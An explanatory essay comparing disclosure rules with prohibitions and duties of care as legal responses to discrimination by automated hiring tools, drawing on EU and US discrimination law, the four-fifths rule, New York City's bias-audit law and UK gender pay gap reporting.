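# Disclosure rules and prohibitions as legal responses to discrimination by automated hiring tools

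## How hiring software can discriminate, and two kinds of legal response

Automated hiring tools are software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends job applicants, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Employers often buy them from a vendor, the company that builds or supplies the tool, and use them to place adverts, read CVs, run games and questionnaires, and analyse recorded video interviews. Much of their appeal is that they can handle large numbers of applicants. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. They also cite a count of over 250 AI tools on the market for human resources departments.

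Automated hiring tools can disadvantage people by race, sex, age or disability, and legislators have responded in two ways. A disclosure rule requires employers to give information to applicants, regulators or the public, but sets no limit on results. A prohibition forbids a discriminatory result, a practice such as reading emotions from a face, or a way of deciding, such as rejecting people without human involvement. Which protects applicants better depends partly on where in the hiring process the harm arises.

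### One application, from advert to recruiter

When a retail chain advertises for a branch manager, discrimination can begin before anyone applies, because ad-delivery services and job platforms choose who sees the vacancy. People also hear about openings and get referrals through their social networks. Fabris and colleagues note that on one professional network, the software that suggests new connections recommended women less often than men with similar success rates. Someone who never sees the advert is not recorded by the employer as a rejected applicant, so this kind of exclusion leaves little trace in hiring statistics.

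Once the application arrives, a parser sorts the CV into fields such as past employers, dates, degrees and skills. Names and spoken languages can correlate heavily with a migration background, and the timbre of a voice in a video interview can indicate sex. Neutral-looking data that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy. Deleting the fields for sex and ethnicity does not remove all information about them, because proxies remain. Some proxies also have legitimate uses. An employer has reason to care whether a branch manager can get to work reliably, but past discrimination shaped who lives near which workplaces, so a score for commuting distance can reproduce the effects of that discrimination in the hiring decision.

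To build the scoring model, a developer collects records of earlier applicants or employees and picks an outcome to predict, such as who got the job, who earned good ratings or who stayed for two years. The model estimates the probability of that outcome from the data in each new application. The tool's standard of a good applicant is therefore whatever that outcome measures. If the chain has promoted few women to branch manager, the model learns the features of the men who hold the job. Fabris and colleagues warn that treating such records as ground truth produces models that reinforce wage gaps and a lack of diversity in senior posts. Stereotypes about competence can also bias supervisors' ratings against women and black employees, and a good personal relationship with the manager can raise an employee's rating. Some game-based assessments simply measure how closely an applicant's play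 resembles that of current staff.

Hiring tools may also measure the wrong thing when they assess disabled applicants. Video-interview models infer personality and "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice, so an applicant with a speech impairment or partial facial paralysis may get a low score for reasons unrelated to the job. More training data will not easily fix this, because disabilities vary so much that any particular one may hardly occur in the data. An adjustment for the individual, such as a different format, more time or a human interviewer, is usually what helps, but applicants can ask for one only after learning what the tool does.

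A score becomes a decision when the employer sets a cut-off or asks for the top 30, and the recruiter may never open the remaining files. Anyone who does review the list can correct a bad ranking or add their own bias. In correspondence studies, researchers send employers applications that are identical except for the applicant's apparent race, and employers have contacted the black applicants less often. Hiring tools should therefore be compared with a human process that has known faults. Fabris and colleagues consider it still an unanswered question whether the software does better than low-tech alternatives.

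The tool's decisions also affect the data used to train its next version. That data comes from the ratings and leaving dates of the people the chain hires. The people the chain rejects generate no such data, so the employer does not find out how well they would have done.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law predates these tools and distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and expressly applies to selection criteria and recruitment conditions. Under the directive, direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on one of those grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a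 protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim pursued through appropriate and necessary means. Employers must also provide reasonable accommodation, meaning the measures a disabled person needs to get access to a job, unless these would impose a disproportionate burden.

Separate directives deal with sex and with racial or ethnic origin. The sex directive (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) follows the same pattern. In *Key Concepts in EU Discrimination Legislation*, O'Cinneide describes the directives' definitions of direct discrimination as essentially identical.

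American lawyers call the two classes disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded black workers. The Supreme Court held that the Act prohibited such requirements even without discriminatory intent. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991, with a defence for practices that are job related and consistent with business necessity.

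An instruction to reject everyone over 55 is direct discrimination. A score that rewards unbroken careers, and so passes fewer women, may be indirect discrimination, but using it is lawful if the employer can justify it. Most of the mechanisms in the branch-manager example are closer to the second case, because nobody instructed the model to favour any group. Proxies make the distinction less clear. If an apparently neutral tool with no field for sex penalises something that nearly all women and hardly any men have on their CVs, it disadvantages much the same people as an explicit rule would have excluded.

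The US government now disputes how far the second class extends. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, starts from the premise that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another. It argues that employers who fear liability for statistical disparities alone will adjust decisions by race, and that the Constitution forbids the government to pressure them into doing so. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to choose between discarding the results of promotion exams on which white firefighters had done better and risking a lawsuit by using them. The opinion concludes that disparate impact should create liability only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer need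 show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

If courts adopted that reading, a scoring model with any plausible link to the job would nearly always survive a legal challenge. *Griggs* poses a problem for the argument because the lower courts in that case had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that those findings were controversial and that the company's conduct carried at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. It concedes that Congress acquiesced in disparate-impact liability in 1991, and its reasoning does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

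### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Indirect discrimination usually first appears as a difference in how often the tool advances applicants from each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for the branch-manager post, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, here 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 0.8.

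- Men: 50 / 100 = 0.5
- Women: 40 / 100 = 0.4
- Impact ratio for women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The usual American benchmark for this ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the text still in the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate, so the rule does not flag it. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it.

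That one applicant does not settle the legal question. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers, calls four-fifths a "rule of thumb" for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies and expressly not a legal definition. In one of its examples, an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, below four-fifths, but the numbers are too small to prove anything. In another, an arrest-record check excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants nationwide. The ratio of their pass rates is about 0.94, well above four-fifths, but the agencies would still find adverse impact because the gap is statistically significant and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded.

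Statisticians instead ask how probable a gap at least this large would be if both groups had the same chance of selection. Courts commonly look for a probability below 5%, which corresponds to a gap of more than about 1.96 standard deviations. Suppose an employer selects 50% of one group and 40% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.8. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap is roughly 1.4 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 in each group, it is about 4.5 standard deviations, which chance would very rarely produce.

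The two measures gave conflicting results in a case about hair tests for drug use in the Boston police. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 on white ones. The difference is more than seven standard deviations from what would be expected if both groups were equally likely to test positive. Yet about 99% of the black group and nearly 100% of the white group passed, a ratio of 0.99. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, Kayatta (2014), writing for a federal appeals court, held that the officers did not also have to show a gap of any particular size to make their initial case. Courthouse News reported the judges' example of a force with 500 black and 1,200 white officers, which could dismiss 90 black officers and no white ones without breaching the four-fifths rule, because 82% of the black officers would remain.

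Another weakness of the ratio for hiring tools is that it changes with the cut-off the employer sets, even when the model stays the same. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off at the men's average passes 50% of men and 42% of women, a ratio of 0.84. A cut-off one standard deviation higher passes 15.9% of men and 11.5% of women, a ratio of 0.73. At two standard deviations above the men's average, the ratio is about 0.61. The guidelines make some allowance for this by recognizing that evidence strong enough to justify using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking people by it.

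Impact ratios also multiply from stage to stage. If a parser, a score and an interview each have a ratio of 0.9, the whole process has a ratio of 0.73, which fails the four-fifths test even though each stage passes it. Under the guidelines, agencies should look at the total selection process first and at its components only if the total shows adverse impact. This order detects the combined disparity, but it can miss a skewed tool when a later stage offsets its effect.

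The guidelines may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional in June 2026, reasoning that they base liability on unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It also objected that the guidelines make employers conduct elaborate studies to prove that ordinary tests are valid. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to the guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules. Law360 reported that the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had yet appeared, and rescission by the EEOC would not bind the other agencies. Rescission would also leave the statute unchanged,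 so the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact.

### What the law can demand

The table groups legal responses by what they require of an employer. It lists duties of care and conditional bans with the prohibitions because, unlike a pure disclosure rule, they restrict what the employer may do.

| Kind of rule | What the employer must do | What the rule leaves open |
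|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure rules** | | |
| Notice | Tell applicants that a tool will assess them | How the tool scores, and whom it rejects |
| Individual explanation | Tell an applicant the main reasons for a decision | Whether those reasons are fair |
| Published audit | Publish figures such as impact ratios | How large a gap is acceptable |
| **Prohibitions and duties** | | |
| Ban on discriminatory results | Avoid direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination | How to find and prevent it |
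| Ban on a practice or input | Give up a technique or a kind of data | Discrimination by every other tool |
| Required human decision | Have a person decide | Whether that person just follows the score |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps in advance to prevent discrimination | What counts as reasonable |
| Conditional ban | Hold off using a tool until stated steps are complete | Depends entirely on the steps |

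Few laws are purely disclosure rules or purely prohibitions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives applicants rights to information and also restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. New York City's Local Law 144 is worded as a conditional ban. It prohibits employers from using a covered tool without a bias audit, an independent yearly calculation of selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. But it sets no limit on the results an audit may show. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 satisfies the audit requirement as well as one with a ratio of 1, so the law works mostly as a disclosure rule, and any penalty for the disparity itself has to come from discrimination law.

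The federal guidelines of 1978 combine the two in the opposite direction, using record-keeping to help enforce a ban. Under them, employers should keep figures on the impact of their selection procedures and have them ready for inspection. If an employer has not kept these figures and has too few members of a group in the job, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data, which a duty to publish does not by itself allow.

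Outright bans on hiring tools are rare, at least in Europe. In *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, Parviainen (2026) sorts the EU rules into bans, obligations, specific duties and rights that applicants must invoke themselves. Parviainen finds that only a few uses, such as social scoring, are categorically banned. Most recruitment systems remain lawful but must meet requirements that Parviainen considers too vague for employers to follow with confidence or for applicants to rely on.

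### Where the two approaches part

Much of the disagreement between supporters of disclosure rules and supporters of prohibitions is about facts. Disclosure rules protect applicants only if employers comply, and an employer that decides for itself whether a law covers its tool can easily avoid disclosing. Audits must also detect discrimination where it exists, which is doubtful when the figure they report changes with the cut-off and omits everyone who never saw the advert. Applicants must also be able to act on what they learn. A woman who reads that a tool advances women at 0.8 times the rate of men still does not know whether it rejected her because she is a woman, or what she could do about it before someone else gets the job.

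Parviainen argues that prohibitions are hard to enforce because applicants often lack the information to notice a breach and have trouble proving one they suspect. Weak enforcement, on this account, also reduces employers' incentive to comply. If that is right, a ban on discriminatory results needs some form of disclosure before anyone can use it. Both prohibitions and disclosure rules may also have side effects. Critics of impact liability expect employers to manage the racial makeup of their hires, and a published audit might lead an employer to fix its tool or to replace it with a process that nobody measures.

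## The case for disclosure

Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, but supporters of disclosure rules argue that the law fails because too few people know enough to use it. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored the application, and an employer that bought the software may not know how it treats different groups. Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020) call this the "transparency gap" in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that applicants cannot demonstrate discrimination because so little is public about how developers build hiring tools and how employers use them.

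Costa and colleagues base their case on how outsiders have discovered bias in the past. Amazon built an experimental CV-screening tool that learned from ten years of the company's own staff records and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The public found out only because Reuters reported it. The researcher Joy Buolamwini showed that face-recognition products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ were less accurate for minorities, which she could do because she was able to run them herself. None of the popular hiring vendors that Costa and colleagues looked at offered comparable access. They tried and failed to get a demonstration of the video-interview platform sold by one vendor, HireVue.

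Under one proposal, employers that use automated hiring software would publish an "algorithmic transparency report", using information supplied by vendors. The report would cover the tool's purpose, the data used to train it, its performance for each protected group and how recruiters use its output. It would leave out the model's inner workings to protect trade secrets.

Costa and colleagues also cite the poor record of disparate-impact claims, which succeeded in only 19.2% of federal appeals between 1984 and 2002. Missing information may explain part of that record, but they also point to the defence that a practice is job related. That defence typically rests on a statistical correlation with performance, and a model selects its inputs for such correlations, so publishing more about the model would not remove the defence.

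### Who would use the information

Applicants need information early enough to act on it. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023) recommended that New York City adopt plain, standard labels for job seekers, modelled on nutrition labels. A "posting label" would summarise the screening process before anyone applies, so that a candidate with a speech impairment could ask for a human interviewer instead of a scored recording. A "decision label" would accompany a rejection and show how the applicant compared with the requirements and with other candidates. The applicant could then correct an error, contest the decision or take a certification exam before reapplying.

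Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, does not regard bias audits as the most important part of the city's law, because a tool can be arbitrary without favouring any group. She and her colleagues tested two products that infer personality from application materials. Crystal often produced different profiles from PDF and raw-text versions of the same CV. Humantic AI produced different profiles from the same person's CV and LinkedIn page. Such a tool could pass men and women at equal rates and still reject people for reasons unrelated to the job, and an impact ratio would not reveal this.

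Notice helps applicants less when they have no alternative. Nicholas Anway points out on the labour-law blog OnLabor that Illinois requires employers to tell candidates when AI will analyse a video interview and to get their consent, but does not require employers to consider anyone who refuses.

Employers could use the same information when they choose a tool. Ineffective software wastes their money and loses them good candidates, so they have a selfish reason to buy something better. Stoyanovich argues that they can compare products only if auditors apply uniform, published criteria. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, draw a parallel with American car makers, which must disclose fuel economy figures that the Environmental Protection Agency audits. But car makers must also meet binding safety standards, so the analogy supports using disclosure alongside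 prohibitions, not instead of them.

Disclosure gives regulators and claimants' lawyers evidence. Anway reports law professor Andrew Selbst's argument that audits should push firms to consider social effects early and create a record of their decisions and tests. Selbst accepts that the profit motive and fear of liability may keep firms from considering those effects early, but argues that the record is useful even when compliance is incomplete. It might show that an employer knew of a disparity or passed over a less biased tool. Evidence of a less biased tool can decide a case in American law, because an employer with a business justification may still be liable if a comparable procedure would have had less adverse impact. An employer that expects its records to end up in court has a reason not to create them, so a voluntary scheme would probably produce little of this evidence.

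Costa and colleagues base much of their case for disclosure on researchers and journalists, who can compare many tools and employers when a single applicant cannot. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica posed as an advertiser and showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race, age and gender. Civil rights organisations sued, and advertisers eventually lost that option. The reporting had this effect partly because discrimination law gave those organisations grounds to sue.

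Usually only the vendor can change a model. If its customers must publish results, a vendor whose tool appears to discriminate risks lost sales and lawsuits, which gives it a reason to test and fix the tool beforehand. Where this works, the published figures will show little of the original problem, because the vendor will have corrected it before publication.

### The arguments from restraint

Disclosure also spares legislators some decisions they may be badly placed to make, such as which measure of fairness to impose. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants for the branch-manager job are qualified, and a tool classifies every applicant correctly. It is equally accurate for men and women, yet its impact ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths. To equalise the selection rates, the employer would have to advance unqualified women or reject qualified men. Costa and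 colleagues doubt that any single rule can settle such conflicts, because fairness depends on context. They would require the vendor to state which measure it chose and why, and leave the press and civil rights groups to judge the choice.

Disclosure rules also keep useful tools legal. Costa and colleagues argue that human recruiters discriminate too, in reply to those who would ban machine learning in hiring until there is agreement on how to use it. They cite 476 hiring tests in Washington and Chicago in 1990, in which the white applicant got further than an equally qualified black applicant one time in five. A ban would also make it harder to find out whether software discriminates less than recruiters do.

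Supporters expect disclosure to cost less than redesigning or abandoning a tool, and to intrude less on vendors. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets them submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs without seeing the code. They concede that such tests cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Legislators can start with disclosure and add obligations later, once the figures show where the harm occurs.

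### Enough, or a first step?

Few of these writers think disclosure is enough by itself. Costa and colleagues come closest, since they oppose a ban and would set no limit on results, but they still count on the Justice Department and civil rights organisations to bring cases. Stoyanovich wants audits to cover age and disability and to test whether a tool works at all. She also says that tools as unstable as the two she tested "cannot be allowed to proliferate", and a label could not prevent that.

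By contrast, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a legal scholar who has argued for mandatory audits, writes in a passage quoted by Anway that for antidiscrimination law a hiring system's efficacy is "a secondary concern" to ensuring that it does not unlawfully discriminate. The research institute Data & Society backs notice and audits in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, but wants the categories that auditors must check, gender and race or ethnicity, to be "a floor, not a ceiling". Colorado's legislature instead replaced a duty of care with disclosure in 2026.

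### Evidence from UK gender pay gap reporting

Gender pay gap reporting in Great Britain tests the mechanism outside AI. Since 2018, employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish annual figures for the mean and median percentage gaps between men's and women's hourly pay, the gaps in bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. The figures go on the employer's website and a searchable government site. The law sets no penalty for a large gap, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission can seek court orders and unlimited fines against employers that do not publish. Like an impact ratio, the pay gap is a group statistic that does not establish discrimination. A large gap may mean that an employer pays women less for the same work, which is illegal, or that men hold more of the senior posts.

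Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared firms within 50 employees of the 250-employee threshold from 2013 to 2021. They classified each firm by its size in 2015, before firms could have changed size in response to the rule. The hourly pay gap at firms just above the threshold narrowed by about 3 percentage points relative to firms just below it, a 19% reduction from a starting gap of 16%. The gap narrowed because men's pay fell 2.9% relative to that of men at the smaller firms, while women's pay did not detectably rise.

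That estimate is somewhat sensitive to the researchers' choices. The effect on the gap loses statistical significance if they classify firms by their size in 2014 or include firms within 100 employees of the threshold, although the slowdown in men's pay persists. The main estimate follows people who stayed with the same employer. When Blundell and colleagues allowed for changes in who worked at each firm, the effect on the gap became smaller and statistically insignificant.

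Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal give a more sceptical evaluation in *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), which compares employers' published figures for the first two years. The gap narrowed only at firms with 250 to 499 staff, and by only 0.41 percentage points. This comparison cannot detect anything employers did before they first published, when supporters of disclosure would expect much of the change. Raghunandan and Rajgopal did find that reported gaps were smaller at firms where pay per head had grown faster from 2015, when the government announced the rule, to 2017. However, Blundell and colleagues found no sign of a reaction before 2018.

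According to PwC's *Bridging the gap*, the median of employers' reported mean pay gaps fell from 13.4% in 2017 to 10.7% in 2025/26. But the national gap had been narrowing since 1997, so the trend alone cannot show what reporting contributed.

Some of the narrowing may not have helped women, because an employer's pay gap shrinks if low-paid women leave, even though nobody's pay has improved. Kemeny, Nathan and colleagues estimate in *Should I stay or should I go?* that the rule raised women's probability of leaving their employer by 1.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The women who left did not systematically move to better-paid occupations. They also found that low-skilled women were among those most affected, but this finding deserves caution because the researchers changed their statistical method between drafts.

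Hiring figures can improve in the same way, without any real gain. If the tool in the earlier branch-manager example advanced 45 men instead of 50, the impact ratio for women would rise from 0.8 to 0.89, though no more women would advance.

### Why employers complied

Headcount determines who must report, so a large employer cannot easily argue that it is exempt. Before the gender pay gap reporting rules took effect, only 3% of 855 firms in a government survey had published their pay gap. The Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023) puts overall compliance above 97% in every year of normal enforcement. In 2019–20, when the regulator suspended enforcement because of the pandemic, compliance fell to 64%. Employers evidently complied partly to avoid fines, as well as to look good.

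Employers also follow one official method, so readers can compare firms. Some firms, though, at first reported bonus gaps as sums of money instead of percentages. The public register makes comparison easy, and the Government Equalities Office says it raised public interest and helped compliance in the first year. Complying costs each firm less than £500 a year. An audit of a hiring tool would probably cost more, because the employer has to pay an independent auditor.

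Some evidence suggests that publicity itself changed employers' conduct. Blundell and colleagues found that firms with larger pay gaps ranked lower in surveys of how women and workers regarded them. Firms that spent more on advertising, and so presumably cared more about their image, seemed to narrow their gaps more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Austria, which requires employers to give pay reports to staff but not to the public, saw no effect on the gap. Denmark also keeps its reports internal, yet men's pay growth slowed there much as it did in Britain, so publicity cannot be the whole explanation.

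The evidence on applicants is mixed. The Government Equalities Office cites an experiment in which over half of women said they would accept 2.5% less pay to avoid an employer with a large gender pay gap. Among employers, 81% had noticed little or no reaction from existing staff to their latest figures.

The British rules are now becoming stricter, as the argument for starting with disclosure predicts. In 2019 only half of employers were taking or planning action on their gender pay gap, though that was up from 21% two years earlier. Under the UK Government's *Employer Action Plans*, large employers will have to commit to at least two actions from spring 2027, about ten years after the original regulations came into force, subject to secondary legislation. The Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Final stage impact assessment* (2026) sets out plans to extend reporting to ethnicity and disability.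 Employers would also have to publish the make-up of their workforce, because otherwise they could shrink a gap by not recruiting disabled or ethnic minority staff. However, the Scottish advocacy group Close the Gap argues in its *Response to the UK Government consultation on equal pay and pay discrimination* (2026) that reporting has made pay discrimination "more invisible" as a cause of the gap.

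A law on hiring tools cannot rely on headcount in the same way, because an employer's duties depend on how it uses its software, and outsiders cannot see that. Data & Society raised this problem while New York City was drafting its rules. The draft appeared to cover only tools that replace human judgement entirely or predominantly, but most employers use software to sort candidates before a person decides. Under such a definition, an employer could avoid publishing anything by presenting its recruiter as the real decision-maker.

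## The case for bans and duties

Better drafting could stop an employer from escaping a disclosure rule by presenting its recruiter as the real decision-maker. Supporters of bans and duties argue that even a well-drafted rule may leave people with full and accurate information about a tool but no way to act on it, and that the law should therefore restrict what employers do with the tool.

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues this in *Data Laws at Work* (2025). The essay examines three EU laws: the GDPR; the 2024 AI Act, which classifies most AI used in employment as high-risk; and the 2024 Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber's.

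### Why information may not protect workers

Data-protection law developed mainly with consumers in mind. A shopper who learns that a website tracks its visitors can refuse or go elsewhere. Dubal argues that EU law treats workers the same way and assumes that those who know about a monitoring system and stay in the job have accepted it. But workers usually cannot opt out without leaving the job, and those on low wages often cannot afford to leave.

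The law also subordinates workers to their employers. Within the limits of statute and contract, an employer may decide when its staff eat, what they wear and how they behave. A worker who challenges the software is therefore challenging someone who can discipline them. EU countries forbid employers to dismiss people merely for using their data rights, but when a dismissal is automated, workers find it hard to show that the stated reason is a pretext. Dubal concludes that workers mainly need secure jobs, predictable wages and dignity, and that rights to information and consent do little to provide them.

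Information rights also leave the most work to the people with the least time and money. Under the GDPR, a worker has to request the data, make sense of it and notice what is missing. Uber gave drivers data from their vehicles' sensors in 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021, and the drivers could not tell whether the company had stopped collecting the data or was withholding it. Some firms have sent files in formats a computer cannot easily analyse. A worker who suspects the answer is incomplete may have to sue.

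Dubal's argument ends with harms that remain lawful after workers discover them. An app may offer two drivers different pay for similar work. If both earn at least the minimum wage and the difference does not disadvantage a protected group, the app has probably broken no employment law. Software may also judge workers against each other instead of a fixed standard. Dubal cites leaked documents showing that Amazon dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom quarter. Publishing that threshold could not protect everyone, because a quarter of the workforce is always in the bottom quarter. The employer can also change the system after explaining it. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, told Dubal, "We understand the logic and then the rule changes."

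Dubal models her proposal on older labour law, which forbids wages below a minimum and sets safety standards for machines. A pure disclosure rule would only make employers reveal the wage or the danger. She would ban the use of automated systems to set wages, make the rules for dismissal or dismiss anyone. She would still require employers to make disclosures, without workers having to invoke a right to them. She also wants regular impact assessments and independent audits, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell.

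### From drivers to job applicants

Dubal's main evidence comes from drivers who won access to information from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, in a Dutch appeal court. She finds that their victories did little to stop arbitrary dismissals or unequal pay. However, when she wrote, Uber had not given the drivers adequate information and had paid penalties instead. Its case is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of what workers could do with a full explanation. Ola's case supports her argument more strongly because the company did release data and an explanation, which the drivers' advocates considered nearly useless.

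None of this evidence is about hiring. The drivers already had work, and their disputes were about pay, trip allocation and dismissal. Dubal's proposed bans also would not cover hiring, although she lists it among the decisions that employers automate.

Some parts of the argument apply to applicants better than others. Legal subordination matters less because an employer does not yet direct an applicant's work and cannot dismiss them for asking questions. But an applicant who objects to a tool may have to give up the job, and using information rights may be even harder for applicants than for drivers. A union and a non-profit organisation brought the drivers' requests together, whereas rejected applicants seldom know who else applied. Ranking works similarly for applicants. If the retail chain interviews the top 30 candidates for branch manager, it still interviews only 30 when everyone knows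 the scoring criteria.

The argument about lawful harms applies only partly to hiring. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, so information revealing it can support a legal claim. Other bad decisions may be lawful, such as a rejection based on one of the unstable personality tools that Stoyanovich tested.

Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but would change the information rights instead of relying on bans. *Data Rights for Workers*, by Kim and Leavitt, favours collective rights and argues that extending current data-protection law to workers would achieve little, because that law treats each person as an individual consumer. One of its examples, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026), is the right to have data deleted, which suits workplaces badly because employers need complete personnel files and records about groups. Deletion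 could cause a similar problem in hiring, since nobody can calculate selection rates from deleted records. Pedrazzi, in *Bridging Law and Code in Algorithmic Management*, is more hopeful about existing rights, and argues that transparency and the right to move one's data can together reduce harm in platform work.

### Whether the test fits the job

A second argument for substantive rules holds however much power workers have. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The answer does not depend on who knows about the device.

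Burrows cites a trucking company that rejected women for driving jobs because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. The EEOC secured relief for them in 2021 under disparate impact law. Telling applicants about the test in advance would not have made it more relevant to the job.

Burrows adds that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. A duty to explain achieves little then, but liability still gives the employer a reason to check that the tool predicts performance, or to stop using it. While Burrows led the EEOC, it joined other federal agencies in declaring, in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), that existing law applies to automated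 systems as it does to other practices.

However, disparate-impact law requires employers to justify a useless test only if it disadvantages a protected group. Burrows herself calls this law "not a complete answer" to badly designed AI. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the law pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Burrows replies that it forbids only unjustified disparities and protects people of every race and sex. Her description of the rule is fair, but it does not establish how employers behave when they fear a lawsuit.

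Employers and their critics can also disagree about what proves that a tool fits the job. In *Regulating Robo-Bosses* (2024), Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, compares recent bills with the Civil Rights Standards that CDT and allied organisations published in 2022. Under those standards, an employer must explain why the traits a tool measures should predict someone's ability to do the work. A correlation between the tool's scores and job performance is not enough on its own.

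The case for requiring an explanation of correlations is partly statistical. Suppose a developer has 1,000 facts about each past employee, none of them relevant to performance, and tests each one at the usual 5% significance level. About 50 will appear to predict performance by chance. Others may predict a supervisor's ratings because the ratings are biased. Requiring an explanation would weaken the correlation-based defence that Costa and colleagues identified.

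### Audits that cover too little

Scherer also argues that a weak audit law can be "worse than doing nothing at all". His example is New York City's bias audit, which does not cover age, disability or any direct discrimination. He believes that leaving out some kinds of discrimination suggests that they matter less, although the law forbids them equally.

Scherer also fears that the law will falsely reassure employers and so speed up the spread of discriminatory tools. Within months of it taking effect, some vendors cited their compliance to advertise tools as "unbiased" or "free of bias", and some displayed audit badges on their product pages. An employer could easily take such a badge as proof that a video-interview tool is lawful, even though nobody has checked how it scores people with speech impairments. The advertisements don't show how many employers believe these claims or buy a tool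 because of them. A partial rule can also be extended later, as the plans for British pay reporting show.

Scherer calls a strong disclosure law "a good start", provided that employers tell candidates what they did to reduce adverse effects and give them the latest discrimination and validity tests, or admit that they have none. He thinks that with this information, rejected candidates would probably have an adequate remedy under existing discrimination law. It makes sense that he has more confidence in disclosure than Dubal does, because he is concerned with discrimination, which is already illegal, while many of the pay practices that trouble Dubal are not.

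### What each kind of rule is meant to fix

Disclosure can fail at different points, and supporters of substantive rules propose different remedies for each. In the simplest case, an employer publishes a bad result and changes nothing. Suppose the retail chain reports an impact ratio of 0.6 for women but still gets plenty of applicants, because people need work. Liability for results makes the chain pay for the disparity unless it can justify the tool. Liability can also influence employers that nobody sues. Burrows credits disparate-impact law with leading employers to reconsider arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements. But liability arises only after applicants have missed out on jobs, and someone has to bring a case.

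Disclosure also reveals only what somebody has measured. A chain that has never tested its tool on disabled applicants has no results to publish. A duty of care makes failing to check for discrimination a breach in itself. In 2023, Emily Black and colleagues proposed a version that would require a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms during model development. Scherer would go further by making employers choose the least discriminatory method that validly measures ability to do the job. American courts can already consider such alternatives, but he reports that they have rarely decided cases on that basis. In 2024, Colorado adopted a duty of care and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, but its replacement law of May 2026 drops all three, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

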